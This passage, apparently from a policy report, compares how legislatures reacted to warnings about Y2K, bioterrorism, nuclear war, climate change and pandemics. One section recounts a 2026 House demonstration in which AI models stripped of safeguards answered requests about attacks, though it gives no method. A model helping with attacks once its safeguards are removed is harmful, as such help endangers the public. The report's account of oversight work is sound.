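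Horn's subcommittee also graded each agency and published the grades. In September 1997, Horn told the House that 11 of 24 agencies had earned a D or an F (*The Year 2000 Problem*, 1997). The average grade was still a D a year later, when Government Executive (1998) called him the top Year 2000 watchdog in the House. By June 1999 the average had risen to a B−, and 14 agencies had an A or A−, according to Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999).

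| Agency | 1996 | September 1997 | June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | A | A− | A |
| Department of State | B | C | A− |
| Department of Education | B | F | A |
| Department of Transportation | F | F | C |
| Department of Defense | C | C− | C− |
| Agency for International Development | A | F | F |

The grades are a poor measure of progress because Horn kept changing the criteria. In 1996 an agency could get an A for a good plan, in 1997 it had to be repairing its systems, and in 1999 it also needed independent audits and contingency plans. The Agency for International Development got its first A partly because it was buying a new computer system, which turned out to have the same fault.

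The grades made a dull management problem easy to report and let Horn embarrass a department every few months. But nobody can say how much of the Department of Education's rise from F to A was due to him, because every agency faced the same deadline and most would have worked harder anyway as it approached. The Agency for International Development was embarrassed as often as any and did not improve.

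In the Senate, Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, started with the banks, writing to financial regulators with a colleague in early 1997. His subcommittee held nine hearings. That November he introduced a bill to make companies disclose how ready they were for Y2K, and he wrote to President Clinton proposing a Y2K "czar". Three months later, Clinton created a council to lead the national effort. On 2 April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to set up a special committee with Bennett as chairman, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The report is a clear record of who asked for what, but the committee was writing about itself and had an interest in appearing important.

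The special committee could not write laws, but it held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. Congress passed two related acts that each gave businesses something they wanted. One protected companies that shared in good faith information about their readiness, and the other discouraged lawsuits over Y2K failures. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. In early 1997 the administration had estimated that repairing the government's systems would cost $2.3 billion, a figure that gave Horn "a hearty laugh". The government eventually spent about $8.5 billion.

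### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some Medicare payments were late, a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, and a few credit card companies billed customers twice. The special committee judged in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the estimated $100 billion the country spent had been necessary. Bennett told the Deseret News, in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, that the problems could have been catastrophic without his committee's work and the repairs.

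*The Y2K scare*, by the economist John Quiggin (2005), argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence is that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the American and Australian governments warned travellers about countries they considered unprepared. If the danger had been as great as predicted, Italy should have had serious failures. Quiggin would have preferred to repair only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and to fix the rest when they failed.

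The committee suggested that some unprepared countries escaped because they had done more work in the last two months than outsiders realised, using tools and lessons from countries that started earlier. Others may have escaped by setting their computers' clocks back or switching to manual operation. Newsday adds that many countries relied less on computers than the United States did. Quiggin considers that explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He also asks why Australia should not have copied the countries that waited, if waiting cost so little. A single country could have done so, but not every country could, because someone had to develop the tools first.

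Quiggin also thinks that officials could have known by mid-1999. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year early, and about twice as many to occur later. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. But a count of zero is statistically consistent with an expected number as high as three, in which case five or six critical failures would be expected afterwards. The lack of reported failures was good evidence that society would not collapse, but weaker evidence that a particular hospital or power company could stop its repairs.

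The critics were clearly right about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, medical devices and factory equipment. In late 1998 experts predicted that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. By the end of 1999 tests suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent, or one chip in every 100,000 rather than 2,000 to 3,000. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) reports that people who attended a conference on the episode also concluded that fewer of these systems had been vulnerable than they had feared.

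Both sides can be partly right, because they are often talking about different computers. Writing 25 years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin accepts that repairs succeeded in large organisations whose essential systems needed correct dates, but complains that officials demanded the same thoroughness from everyone, to the point of checking microwave ovens. A software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems replied that his team had found faults that could have delayed patients' tests. Neither Australia nor the United States seriously studied the costs and benefits afterwards, so nobody knows how much of the spending was useful.

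Legislators usually get little credit for preventing a disaster, but Y2K made caution the safer choice politically. An official who recommended waiting would save some money but be blamed for any failure, while one who recommended repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Because of the deadline, many of the same people would still be in their jobs when any blame was assigned.

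### Exercises, novels and films

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former officials acted out a smallpox attack on the United States in an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies had designed it with three other organisations. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country and soon ran short. In the scenario, the disease spread to 25 states and killed 1,000 people in less than two weeks.

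Dark Winter had a documented effect on congressional attention. Nunn and Keating described their experience to a House subcommittee that July, and Nunn spoke to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 5 September. The effect on policy is much less certain. That autumn, after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Dark Winter had given officials a vivid reason to worry about smallpox in particular, but the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, and the real attacks would have been a strong reason to buy more. Some experts also objected that the designers had assumed smallpox would spread faster than it did in past outbreaks, so the exercise may have drawn attention to the danger while exaggerating its size.

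People often trace President Clinton's interest in biological weapons to *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 thriller by Richard Preston in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. The New York Times reported in 1998 that the book had alarmed Clinton enough for him to ask officials whether its plot was credible. He met outside scientists that April, and in June he asked Congress for another $294 million to prepare for terrorist attacks, including money for a stockpile of medicines.

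There is good evidence that Clinton read the novel and asked about it, but not that he would have done less without it. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo had already released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and in 1996 Congress had paid to train American cities for chemical and biological attacks. In November 1997, Defence Secretary William Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten a city. People tell a similar story about President George W. Bush's influenza plan and a history book.

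*The Day After*, which shows Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war, has the strongest reputation of any film for changing policy. Around 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. President Reagan had seen it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", which is unusually direct evidence of how a film affected a president. People often cite the film as an explanation for the arms treaty that Reagan signed with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987.

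Reagan's feelings are much better documented than any resulting change in his policy. He had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the broadcast, as planned. Over the next four years Gorbachev came to power and the two sides negotiated at length, so the treaty had other causes. A well-known telegram, in which Reagan supposedly thanked the director, Nicholas Meyer, for the film's part in the treaty, seems never to have existed, and Meyer called it a myth. Researchers who surveyed viewers before and after the broadcast also found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy.

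### The House demonstration of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed-door demonstration of AI models without their usual safeguards. Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre showed how these models responded to requests about attacks, and members could type in their own requests. For comparison, the centre's research also included models with safeguards, which refused such requests. The researchers concealed the names of the models used in the session, according to *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026).

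Members left the session alarmed. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, said a model had answered his request in under three seconds. August Pfluger of Texas called the experience "very scary" and said Congress and the executive branch needed to work with industry on "guardrails". Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easily anyone could get these tools and said Congress was "light years behind". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that the session had made committee members feel a new urgency about regulating AI.

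The members made these statements to reporters minutes after a frightening experience, so, like the Belgian MPs' answers about protests, the statements do not show what the members did later. All four members Nickel quoted were Republicans, which is notable because their party's president was urging Congress to override state AI laws. But unimpressed members had less reason to talk to the press.

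The committee stayed interested in AI and received several briefings from AI companies that spring, including a live demonstration in May of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. On 4 June, Ogles's subcommittee held a public hearing on AI and cybersecurity, where the witnesses included representatives of Google and an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), the testimony covered AI-assisted hacking, Chinese efforts to copy American models, and weak security in state and local government. The April session had instead been about how a model without safeguards could help a terrorist.

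It is hard to credit the demonstration with what followed, because Garbarino had already been meeting technology executives privately and his committee had held several hearings on AI and national security. The release of Mythos to selected users was enough to explain the new attention to hacking. In July two House members from different parties, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connects that bill to an incident OpenAI had disclosed a few days before, not to the April session.

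### Cost, opponents and a clear request

| Case | Cost of acting | Organised industry opposition | What officials were asked to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet on Jupiter, 1994 | About $10 million a year | None | Find one-kilometre objects within ten years | A survey that eventually found about 95 per cent |
| Apophis, 2004 | Far more than NASA's $4 million a year | None | Find 140-metre objects | A law in 2005, but a missed deadline |
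| Y2K | About $100 billion nationally | None to repairs, though some companies resisted disclosure | Repair essential systems by 1 January 2000 | Extensive repairs and two laws |
| Dark Winter | Hundreds of millions for vaccine | None | Buy vaccine and plan for an attack | Two hearings before the real attacks |
| *The Cobra Event* | $294 million requested | None | Nothing specific | A president's questions and possibly a larger request |
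| *The Day After* | Concessions in arms control | Mostly political and military | Nothing specific | A diary entry |
| House AI demonstration | Depends on the rule | Likely for strict rules | "Guardrails", but no particular bill | Public statements, then more briefings and a hearing |

Legislators found it easiest to act early when action was cheap and nobody had a strong reason to object, as with the first asteroid survey. A clear request also helped, but it was not always enough. In the 2005 law, Congress set NASA a precise target and a deadline but did not fund the work, and NASA missed the target.

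Y2K is the only case in which people spent enormous sums before any serious harm occurred. They did so partly because there was a deadline and partly because a bank repairing its own computers was mostly protecting itself, so Congress did not have to force one group to pay for the safety of another. The Grid Storm Act has neither advantage, because no one knows when a storm will come and most of the losses from a long blackout would fall on the electricity companies' customers.

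Like famous disasters, these cases are a biased sample, because nobody keeps a list of the exercises and novels that officials ignored. The House demonstration is useful partly because reporters described it before anyone knew whether a law would follow. It let members see a danger for themselves, whereas the asteroid campaigners had to wait for a comet to make theirs visible. But the asteroid campaigners had a survey plan with a price, and Zelizer's veterans briefings concerned bills that a member could sign the same week. In April 2026, members who wanted "guardrails" still had to decide what the word meant, who would have to put them in place and what would happen to models that anyone could already download.

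## Climate change and the path from expert warnings to party votes

Climate scientists had a harder request for Congress than astronomers, who had asked for something cheap that hurt no industry. Any serious remedy for climate change means burning less coal, oil and gas or paying more to burn them. *Climate Change in Congressional Hearings* (Johnson, 2016) finds that scientists warned American policymakers of the danger in the 1950s and that industry began to push back in the 1960s. Congress has since held hundreds of hearings on the subject, and over the same period members' votes on it came to depend almost entirely on their party.

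### Hansen's testimony and the rise in hearings

In 1965 a report to President Johnson called the burning of fossil fuels a "vast geophysical experiment" and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. According to farmdoc daily (2022), the report did not lead to substantial action in Congress, and only occasional hearings followed.

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee in November 1987 that the world was warming, but few people noticed. On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave in Washington, he told the same committee that he was 99 per cent confident the warming was not a chance fluctuation. The next day his testimony was on the front page of the New York Times.

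Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, searched congressional records for hearings on global warming and climate change. They found only two between 1969 and 1984, three in 1987, eight in 1988 and 21 in 1989, and then about eight a year until 2006. Coverage in four American newspapers also jumped in 1988.

Hansen probably contributed to the rise, but these counts cannot separate the effect of his testimony from that of other events that summer. A history of climate governance published by Open Philanthropy says that the heatwave and drought of 1988 raised public concern. Governments also created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that year to assess the science and began the diplomacy that led to a climate treaty in 1992. The timing of Hansen's testimony seems to have mattered, since he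 had given a similar warning seven months earlier and attracted little notice.

The next jump in hearings was larger. Vedlitz and colleagues had counted 168 up to 2006. The Bush School of Government and Public Service reports a later count by some of the same researchers, which found 253 between 1969 and 2007. If both counts used the same rules, about a third of all the hearings took place in 2007. A broader count, which includes any hearing where someone brought up climate change, gives 108 for 2007, 75 for 2008 and 88 for 2009.

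Democrats took control of both chambers in January 2007, which may explain part of the jump. But *Analyzing Climate Change Debates in the U.S. Congress* (Park, Liu and Vedlitz, 2014) found similar levels of attention under Democratic and Republican Congresses between 1976 and 2006. The two parties used the hearings differently, and Democratic Congresses tended to seek scientific evidence that the climate was changing.

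Hearings may also be a poor way to inform members. Congressional staff told Vedlitz and colleagues that hearings mostly put things on the record, and that members learned more from briefings and informal conversations. The minority party usually chose one witness on each panel. A panel of five might therefore have four witnesses who accepted the science and one sceptic, which made it look as though a fifth of scientists disagreed.

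### What drove attention from 1969 to 2005

Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), in *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, tested several explanations at once. They measured congressional attention by hearings and news attention by articles in the New York Times, of which they found 4,197. They then looked at three kinds of outside influence:

- Indicators of the problem, for which they used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and an index of extreme weather in the United States.
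- High-profile international events, such as climate conferences.
- Feedback from climate science, meaning the flow of new research.

They used vector autoregression, a method for series that may influence each other over time. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

hearings now = A × earlier hearings + B × earlier news stories + C × problem indicators + D × international events + E × climate science + F × party control

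A second equation does the same for news stories. In the first equation, A measures inertia, since a committee that has held one hearing may find it easier to hold another. B shows whether Congress follows the press, and its counterpart in the second equation shows whether the press follows Congress.

All three outside influences generally raised attention, though they affected the newspaper and Congress differently. This supports Kingdon's view that indicators, events and feedback can each bring a problem onto the agenda. However, carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew over those 37 years. Governments also hold international conferences when they are already paying attention, so conferences are not independent causes in the way an earthquake is.

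Climate change therefore reached the agenda without a focusing event in Birkland's sense. A conference is neither sudden nor harmful, and officials know its date years in advance. Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2012), in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, similarly found that weather played only a minor part in explaining newspaper coverage in Australia, Germany and India, while international political events and environmental groups' activities mattered more.

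### Thirty years of votes

Most of the main American proposals to limit emissions relied on cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them.

| Date | What members voted on | For and against | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Senate: the Byrd-Hagel resolution, opposing any climate treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy | 95–0 | President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the Kyoto Protocol |
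| October 2003 | Senate: the McCain-Lieberman cap-and-trade bill | 43–55 | The bill failed |
| 2007 | House: a motion to delete a non-binding endorsement of mandatory limits | 153–274 | The endorsement stayed in the bill |
| June 2008 | Senate: ending debate on the Lieberman-Warner cap-and-trade bill | 48–36 | The motion fell short of the 60 votes it needed |
| June 2009 | House: the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill | 219–212 | The Senate never voted on it |
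| August 2022 | Both chambers: the Inflation Reduction Act, with tax credits for clean energy | Senate 51–50, House 220–207 | It became law |
| July 2025 | Both chambers: a budget bill that cut back those credits | Senate 51–50, House 218–214 | It became law |

The Senate vote for the Byrd-Hagel resolution was unanimous, but not every senator who supported it opposed climate policy. Some opposed any limit on emissions, while others wanted a treaty that also covered China and India. John Kerry voted for the resolution and sponsored a cap-and-trade bill twelve years later.

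The votes of 2007 and 2009 show how much support can shrink when a proposal would impose economic costs. In 2007, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), 274 members of the House voted to keep a statement endorsing mandatory limits. Two years later, 219 voted for a bill that would have imposed them, 55 fewer, although Democrats had gained seats in the meantime. The two Houses had different members and the questions were not identical, so the difference is only a rough measure of how many members endorsed limits in principle but would not vote for them.

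Floor speeches on climate change also increased, as hearings had. Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2021), in *'Time to Wake Up'*, collected 2,727 floor speeches from 1996 to 2015 that used phrases such as "global warming" at least twice. The number peaked between 2007 and 2009, and the busiest week was in June 2008, when the Senate debated the Lieberman-Warner bill. Republicans spoke readily against it, but most Democrats kept quiet because petrol cost nearly $4 a gallon and they did not want to be seen raising energy costs. When the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill the following year, Senate Democrats again avoided taking a position.

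Later speeches show that one enthusiast can inflate a measure of attention. In April 2012 Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, began giving a weekly speech on the climate. From then until 2015 he gave 32 per cent of climate speeches by Senate Democrats. In his 200th speech, in March 2018, he condemned the Senate for persistently failing to take up the issue at all.

### Why a House majority was not enough

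Most bills in the Senate need 60 of its 100 votes, the number required to end a filibuster, in which opponents block a bill by refusing to let debate finish. In the House vote on Waxman-Markey, 83 per cent of voting Democrats supported the bill (211 to 44), compared with 5 per cent of voting Republicans (8 to 168).

For most of 2010 the Senate had 59 members who sat with the Democrats and 41 Republicans. If senators had split in the same proportions as House members of their own party, the bill would have won about 49 votes from the Democratic side and 2 from the Republicans, for a majority of 51 but nine short of the 60 it needed. Even if all 59 members on the Democratic side had voted yes, the bill would still have needed a Republican vote.

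Kerry spent months negotiating a new version with Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican. They hoped to win votes by allowing more offshore drilling, but Graham withdrew in April 2010, and the Deepwater Horizon spill made drilling a much less attractive concession. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, announced that he did not have the votes. Mayer (2012), in *Stories of Climate Change*, describes a decade that began with optimism among supporters of climate action and ended in "dashed hopes".

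Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that avoids the filibuster and needs only a simple majority. They held 50 Senate seats, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. No Republican in either chamber voted for the bill, so any single Democratic senator could have stopped it. Joe Manchin of West Virginia had shot a copy of the cap-and-trade bill with a rifle in a 2010 campaign advertisement. He held out for more than a year before agreeing to a smaller package.

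Reconciliation also made the law easier to undo. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, and Vice President J. D. Vance broke another 50–50 tie. Their bill ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and phased out those for wind and solar power years early, but kept support for some other technologies, including nuclear power. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least 19 of the 21 voted to cut credits they had publicly supported.

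### How counter-lobbying works

Counter-lobbying is an organised effort to keep a risk off the agenda or weaken the response to it. It has taken two main forms on climate change. In one, companies and their allies cast doubt on the problem. The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal and car companies funded from 1989, ran large advertising campaigns questioning climate science. It disbanded in 2002, after the scientific consensus had strengthened and the group had lost credibility.

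Doubt may delay action by drawing discussion away from remedies. Vedlitz and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of 608 newspaper articles proposed some solution to climate change. The odds of proposing one were about half as high in articles that linked the issue to scientific research, often by reporting on uncertainty. This correlation doesn't show that doubt was the cause, since an article about a new ice core has less reason to discuss policies such as taxes, whether or not it mentions uncertainty.

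The Bush School reports that 86 per cent of expert witnesses who expressed a view told Congress the world was warming, so doubt about climate change did not come mainly from them. Republican Congresses were more likely to invite sceptics, but even then most experts agreed that warming was real and caused by people.

The second form is direct lobbying over bills. In *The Climate Lobby* (2018), the American sociologist Robert Brulle used lobbyists' disclosure reports to estimate that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress about climate change from 2000 to 2016, about 3.9 per cent of all reported lobbying expenditure. Electricity companies spent about $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. Together, these three sectors spent about nine times as much as environmental organisations ($48 million) and the renewable energy industry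 ($79 million) combined. Annual spending was highest around 2009, when Congress was considering Waxman-Markey.

These totals do not show how much anyone spent opposing climate policy, because disclosure reports list the bill but not whether the filer supported or opposed it. Some electricity companies supported cap-and-trade and lobbied for free permits. The peak in 2009 also suggests that a serious bill attracts lobbying, so a link between heavy spending and failed bills would not prove that the spending made them fail.

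Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to solve this problem in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019). They used share prices to estimate which companies expected to gain or lose from Waxman-Markey, and compared those expectations with what each company spent on lobbying. They estimate that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 per cent. By that estimate, the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing even without lobbying.

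### How climate change became a party issue

Republicans and Democrats responded in similar ways when climate change first attracted political attention, according to *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023). Guber and colleagues found that the two parties' speeches covered similar topics in 1996 and then diverged. Democrats talked more about extreme weather, public health and green jobs, while Republicans concentrated on the cost of particular policies and on energy production. Emissions trading had once been popular with conservatives because it relied on markets.

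Party sorting occurs when people who hold a view gather in one party and those who reject it gather in the other. It can block a bill without changing how many members support it. Suppose the Grid Storm Act reaches a Senate with 55 members of one party and 45 of the other. Before sorting, 30 members of the first party and 25 of the second support the bill. After sorting, 53 and 2 support it, so the total is 55 in both cases.

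Supporters need five more votes to end a filibuster. Before sorting, those votes could come from any of 25 opponents in the first party and 20 in the second. After sorting, the first party has only two opponents left, so at least three votes must come from second-party members willing to break with nearly all their colleagues. Sorting also makes support for the bill depend more on which party wins elections. If the second party takes five seats from the first and the new members vote like the rest of their party, support stays at about 55 in the unsorted Senate but falls to about 50 in the sorted one.

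On 126 climate bills that passed or failed narrowly, Republican legislators took the climate-sceptic side 93.2 per cent of the time and Democrats 3.0 per cent. Close votes exaggerate the division because bills that both parties support usually pass easily. Even so, experts had almost no one left to persuade on these bills, where a few votes could have changed the outcome.

These divisions seem to have influenced voters. Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined many polls into a quarterly measure of Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2011. Their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network describes how they tested this measure against extreme weather, scientific publications, news coverage, the economy and politicians' behaviour. Conflict between the parties had a major effect, followed by the state of the economy. Droughts, hurricanes, heatwaves, floods and new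 research in scientific journals had no detectable effect. Concern was highest in 2006 and 2007, when Democrats and Republicans in Congress agreed most.

This is the best evidence that party leaders moved opinion more than scientific information did, but it rests on about 40 quarterly observations. Politicians also watch the polls, so voters may also influence leaders. Bad weather may still matter locally. Economists who compared weather with congressional votes from 2004 to 2011 found that members were more likely to take the environmental side when their home state had unusual weather.

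Analysts also disagree about which politicians made Republican voters sceptical about climate change. In one account, the industry's campaign of doubt and the Republican leaders who repeated it were responsible. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank often critical of mainstream environmental groups, argues that this campaign peaked in the late 1990s and that most Republicans heard about climate change from politicians they already opposed. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, for example, presented the best-known film on the subject. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, in *Party cues in the news*, also connect Republican scepticism to a reaction against Democratic politicians. The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet, writing for Big Think, calls the denial movement only one factor in public ambivalence, and perhaps a lesser one.

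The explanations are compatible. In the same news report, a Republican voter could have heard Gore demand action and a Republican senator call the science doubtful. The voter would have learned from both statements which side the party was on. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) concludes that once an issue has become part of party identity, knowing more about it does not automatically make people more concerned.

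Some Democrats now think they would be better off not talking about climate change. In 2026, Inside Climate News' *Elected Democrats Have Embraced 'Climate Hushing'* described a debate within the party over whether to drop the subject and talk about energy prices instead. According to the party's review of its 2024 defeat, its message on climate and green energy had made workers in traditional industries anxious about their jobs.

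### Cost, regional interests and Senate rules

A simpler explanation for the failures is that cutting emissions was expensive, and the expense fell unevenly. The 44 House Democrats who opposed Waxman-Markey voted against their own leaders, so party loyalty cannot explain their votes. Many came from districts that depended on coal, farming or heavy industry. In interviews, staff told Vedlitz and colleagues that coal companies and local chambers of commerce influenced members' positions regardless of the science. In the researchers' 2007 survey, the public supported measures against climate change as long as they did not raise taxes or the price of important goods.

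Members of Congress could also agree about the science and still disagree about what to do. Researchers who mapped four years of congressional hearings found increasing consensus on the science but continued division over the choice of policy and its economic effects. House hearings in early 2019 followed the same pattern. Democrats had just regained the House and held more than a dozen climate hearings by the end of February. At the science committee's first climate hearing, there was little dispute over the science, and both parties called for investment in clean energy, according to Jonny Behrens (2019) in *House Hearings Open New Chapter in Congressional Climate Change Debate*.

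The filibuster explains much of why the Senate did not pass Waxman-Markey in 2010, since the bill might have won a bare majority there. But the estimate of 51 votes assumes that senators would have voted like House members of their party. Coal and oil states with small populations have as many senators as California, so the bill could easily have received fewer than 50 votes.

The Inflation Reduction Act needed no Republican votes to end a filibuster, and it paid people to use clean energy instead of charging them to pollute. If cost and Senate rules had been the only obstacles to climate legislation, some Republicans should have supported the act, especially those whose districts stood to gain factories, but none did. Cost and the filibuster therefore explain the defeat of 2010 better than they explain the party-line votes of 2022 and 2025. This evidence is limited, though, because the act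 also raised taxes on large companies and let the government negotiate drug prices, which gave Republicans other reasons to oppose it.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain passed a climate law with almost no opposition during the same years. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the "Big Ask", a campaign for a law that would make the government cut emissions every year. Nearly 200,000 people contacted their MPs about it. Supporters in Parliament put the request into an early day motion, a formal statement that MPs can sign but the House of Commons rarely debates. Of the 646 MPs, 412 (64 per cent) signed it.

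Signing an early day motion is even easier for an MP than cosponsoring a bill is for a member of Congress. But this motion contained a specific request and a majority of the Commons signed it, so ministers knew that a bill would pass. The government announced one in November 2006. In October 2008 the Commons approved the Climate Change Act on its final reading by 463 votes to 3.

The campaign probably helped, though how much is unknown, and the parties were also competing for voters who cared about the environment. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, used the issue to change his party's image and publicly backed the campaign's demand. *Explaining Radical Policy Change* (2014), by Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs, gives party competition much of the credit for Labour's climate policies in this period. Jacobs had advised the Labour prime minister Gordon Brown, so he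 had first-hand knowledge but also a reason to emphasise what politicians did.

The law was also easier to pass in Britain because a government with a majority controls most of the time in the Commons, and MPs cannot filibuster a government bill as senators can. Coal mining also employed far fewer people than it once had. The act postponed the hardest choices by requiring an 80 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050 without specifying which households would pay more for energy or have to replace their boilers. In that respect, the vote was more like the House's endorsement of limits in 2007 than its vote on Waxman-Markey, although the British target was legally binding.

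The act was meant to keep later governments from neglecting climate change. It requires ministers to set "carbon budgets", which are limits on total emissions over five years, about twelve years before each one begins. An independent body of experts, now called the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress, and ministers must reply. The committee cannot force them to act, but its reports put climate policy back on the agenda even in a year without a flood, an election or a protest, much as expiring laws make Congress return to old issues.

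In 2019 Parliament raised the target from 80 per cent to net zero, which required Britain to remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted. The Commons approved the change after a short debate and without a recorded vote. This easy agreement saved time, but it meant few MPs had to defend the cost to their constituents.

The consensus later weakened. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election, arguing that the act made energy more expensive. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who introduced the net zero target, called the promise a "catastrophic mistake". The British Parliament can repeal any ordinary law by a simple majority, so the committee and its budgets will last only as long as most MPs support them or have other priorities. They have lasted much longer than the American tax credits,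 which one party passed alone and the other began to dismantle within three years.

### The National Emergency Briefing of November 2025

Eight weeks after Badenoch's announcement, campaigners tried to restore a sense of urgency by briefing politicians directly. On 27 November 2025, ten experts spoke at the National Emergency Briefing in Central Hall Westminster, near Parliament, about what climate change and the loss of nature would mean for food, health, national security and the economy. The organisers, whose campaign has the same name, say that more than 1,200 politicians and leaders from business, culture, faith, sport and the media attended. Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *When Nature Fails, So Do We* (2025) says that civil servants, mayors and activists were also there.

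Most of the audience at the National Emergency Briefing were not legislators. According to *UK's first National Emergency Briefing on the Climate & Nature*, a forum post that appears to repeat the organisers' text, 81 MPs (about one in eight) and 52 members of the House of Lords signed up. Other people arrived without tickets, and some who signed up may not have come, so the number of MPs who heard the experts is uncertain.

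The speakers called for emergency action on a wartime scale. In an open letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the heads of the main broadcasters, the organisers also made a narrower request, that the government give the public a similar briefing on television. *What we told UK leaders about climate and nature* (Behrens, 2025) gives a speaker's account of the day. Ministers could grant a televised briefing in a week, whereas a wartime mobilisation would need years of laws and budgets, and the audience had no bill for these to vote on.

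In May 2026 MPs tabled an early day motion about the briefing. It had signatures from 95 MPs, or 15 per cent of the Commons, when UK Parliament's *National Emergency Briefing* (2026) recorded the total, compared with 64 per cent for the Big Ask. The campaign also turned the briefing into a film, which communities across the country were showing and discussing with their MPs, according to Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *People's Emergency Briefing* (2026).

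Nobody tested whether the briefing changed what MPs knew or did. The MPs who spent a Thursday morning there were probably already more concerned about the climate than their colleagues, and many of them might have signed the motion without attending.

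## Pandemic preparedness and why attention fades after a crisis

Climate change stayed on the agenda for decades, but congressional interest in pandemics has risen and fallen with outbreaks. Members hold hearings and approve emergency funding while an outbreak is in the news, and most turn to other issues when it ends.

Congress had been warned about pandemics before COVID-19. In *Assessing US Congressional Exposure to the Issue of Emerging Infectious Disease Risk* (2022), Ellen Carlin and Ryan Remmel counted 167 congressional hearings on emerging infectious diseases between 1995 and 2019. Carlin, a former House staffer, had heard politicians claim that nobody could have predicted COVID-19 after it arrived. Field (2022) describes some of what members heard at hearings in *If 167 hearings didn't prepare Congress for the COVID pandemic, what will?* A 2009 hearing covered the disruption that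 closing schools would cause, a 2014 hearing covered the difficulty of developing drugs and vaccines against coronaviruses, and a 2016 hearing covered the risk that a biological threat could overwhelm hospitals.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of why interest fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans' concern about a domestic problem depends less on how bad the problem is than on a cycle of alarm and boredom, which has five stages:

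1. In the pre-problem stage, specialists are worried but the public has not noticed. The bird flu virus H5N1 had been at this stage since 1997, when it killed six people in Asia.
2. In the stage of alarmed discovery, a dramatic event frightens people, who also become confident that the government can soon solve the problem.
3. People then realise what a solution would cost, including sacrifices by groups that benefit from the way things are.
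4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem because it threatens them, and others get bored. By this time a newer issue is usually reaching its own second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that the government created in the second stage usually survive, so the problem still gets more attention than before its discovery.

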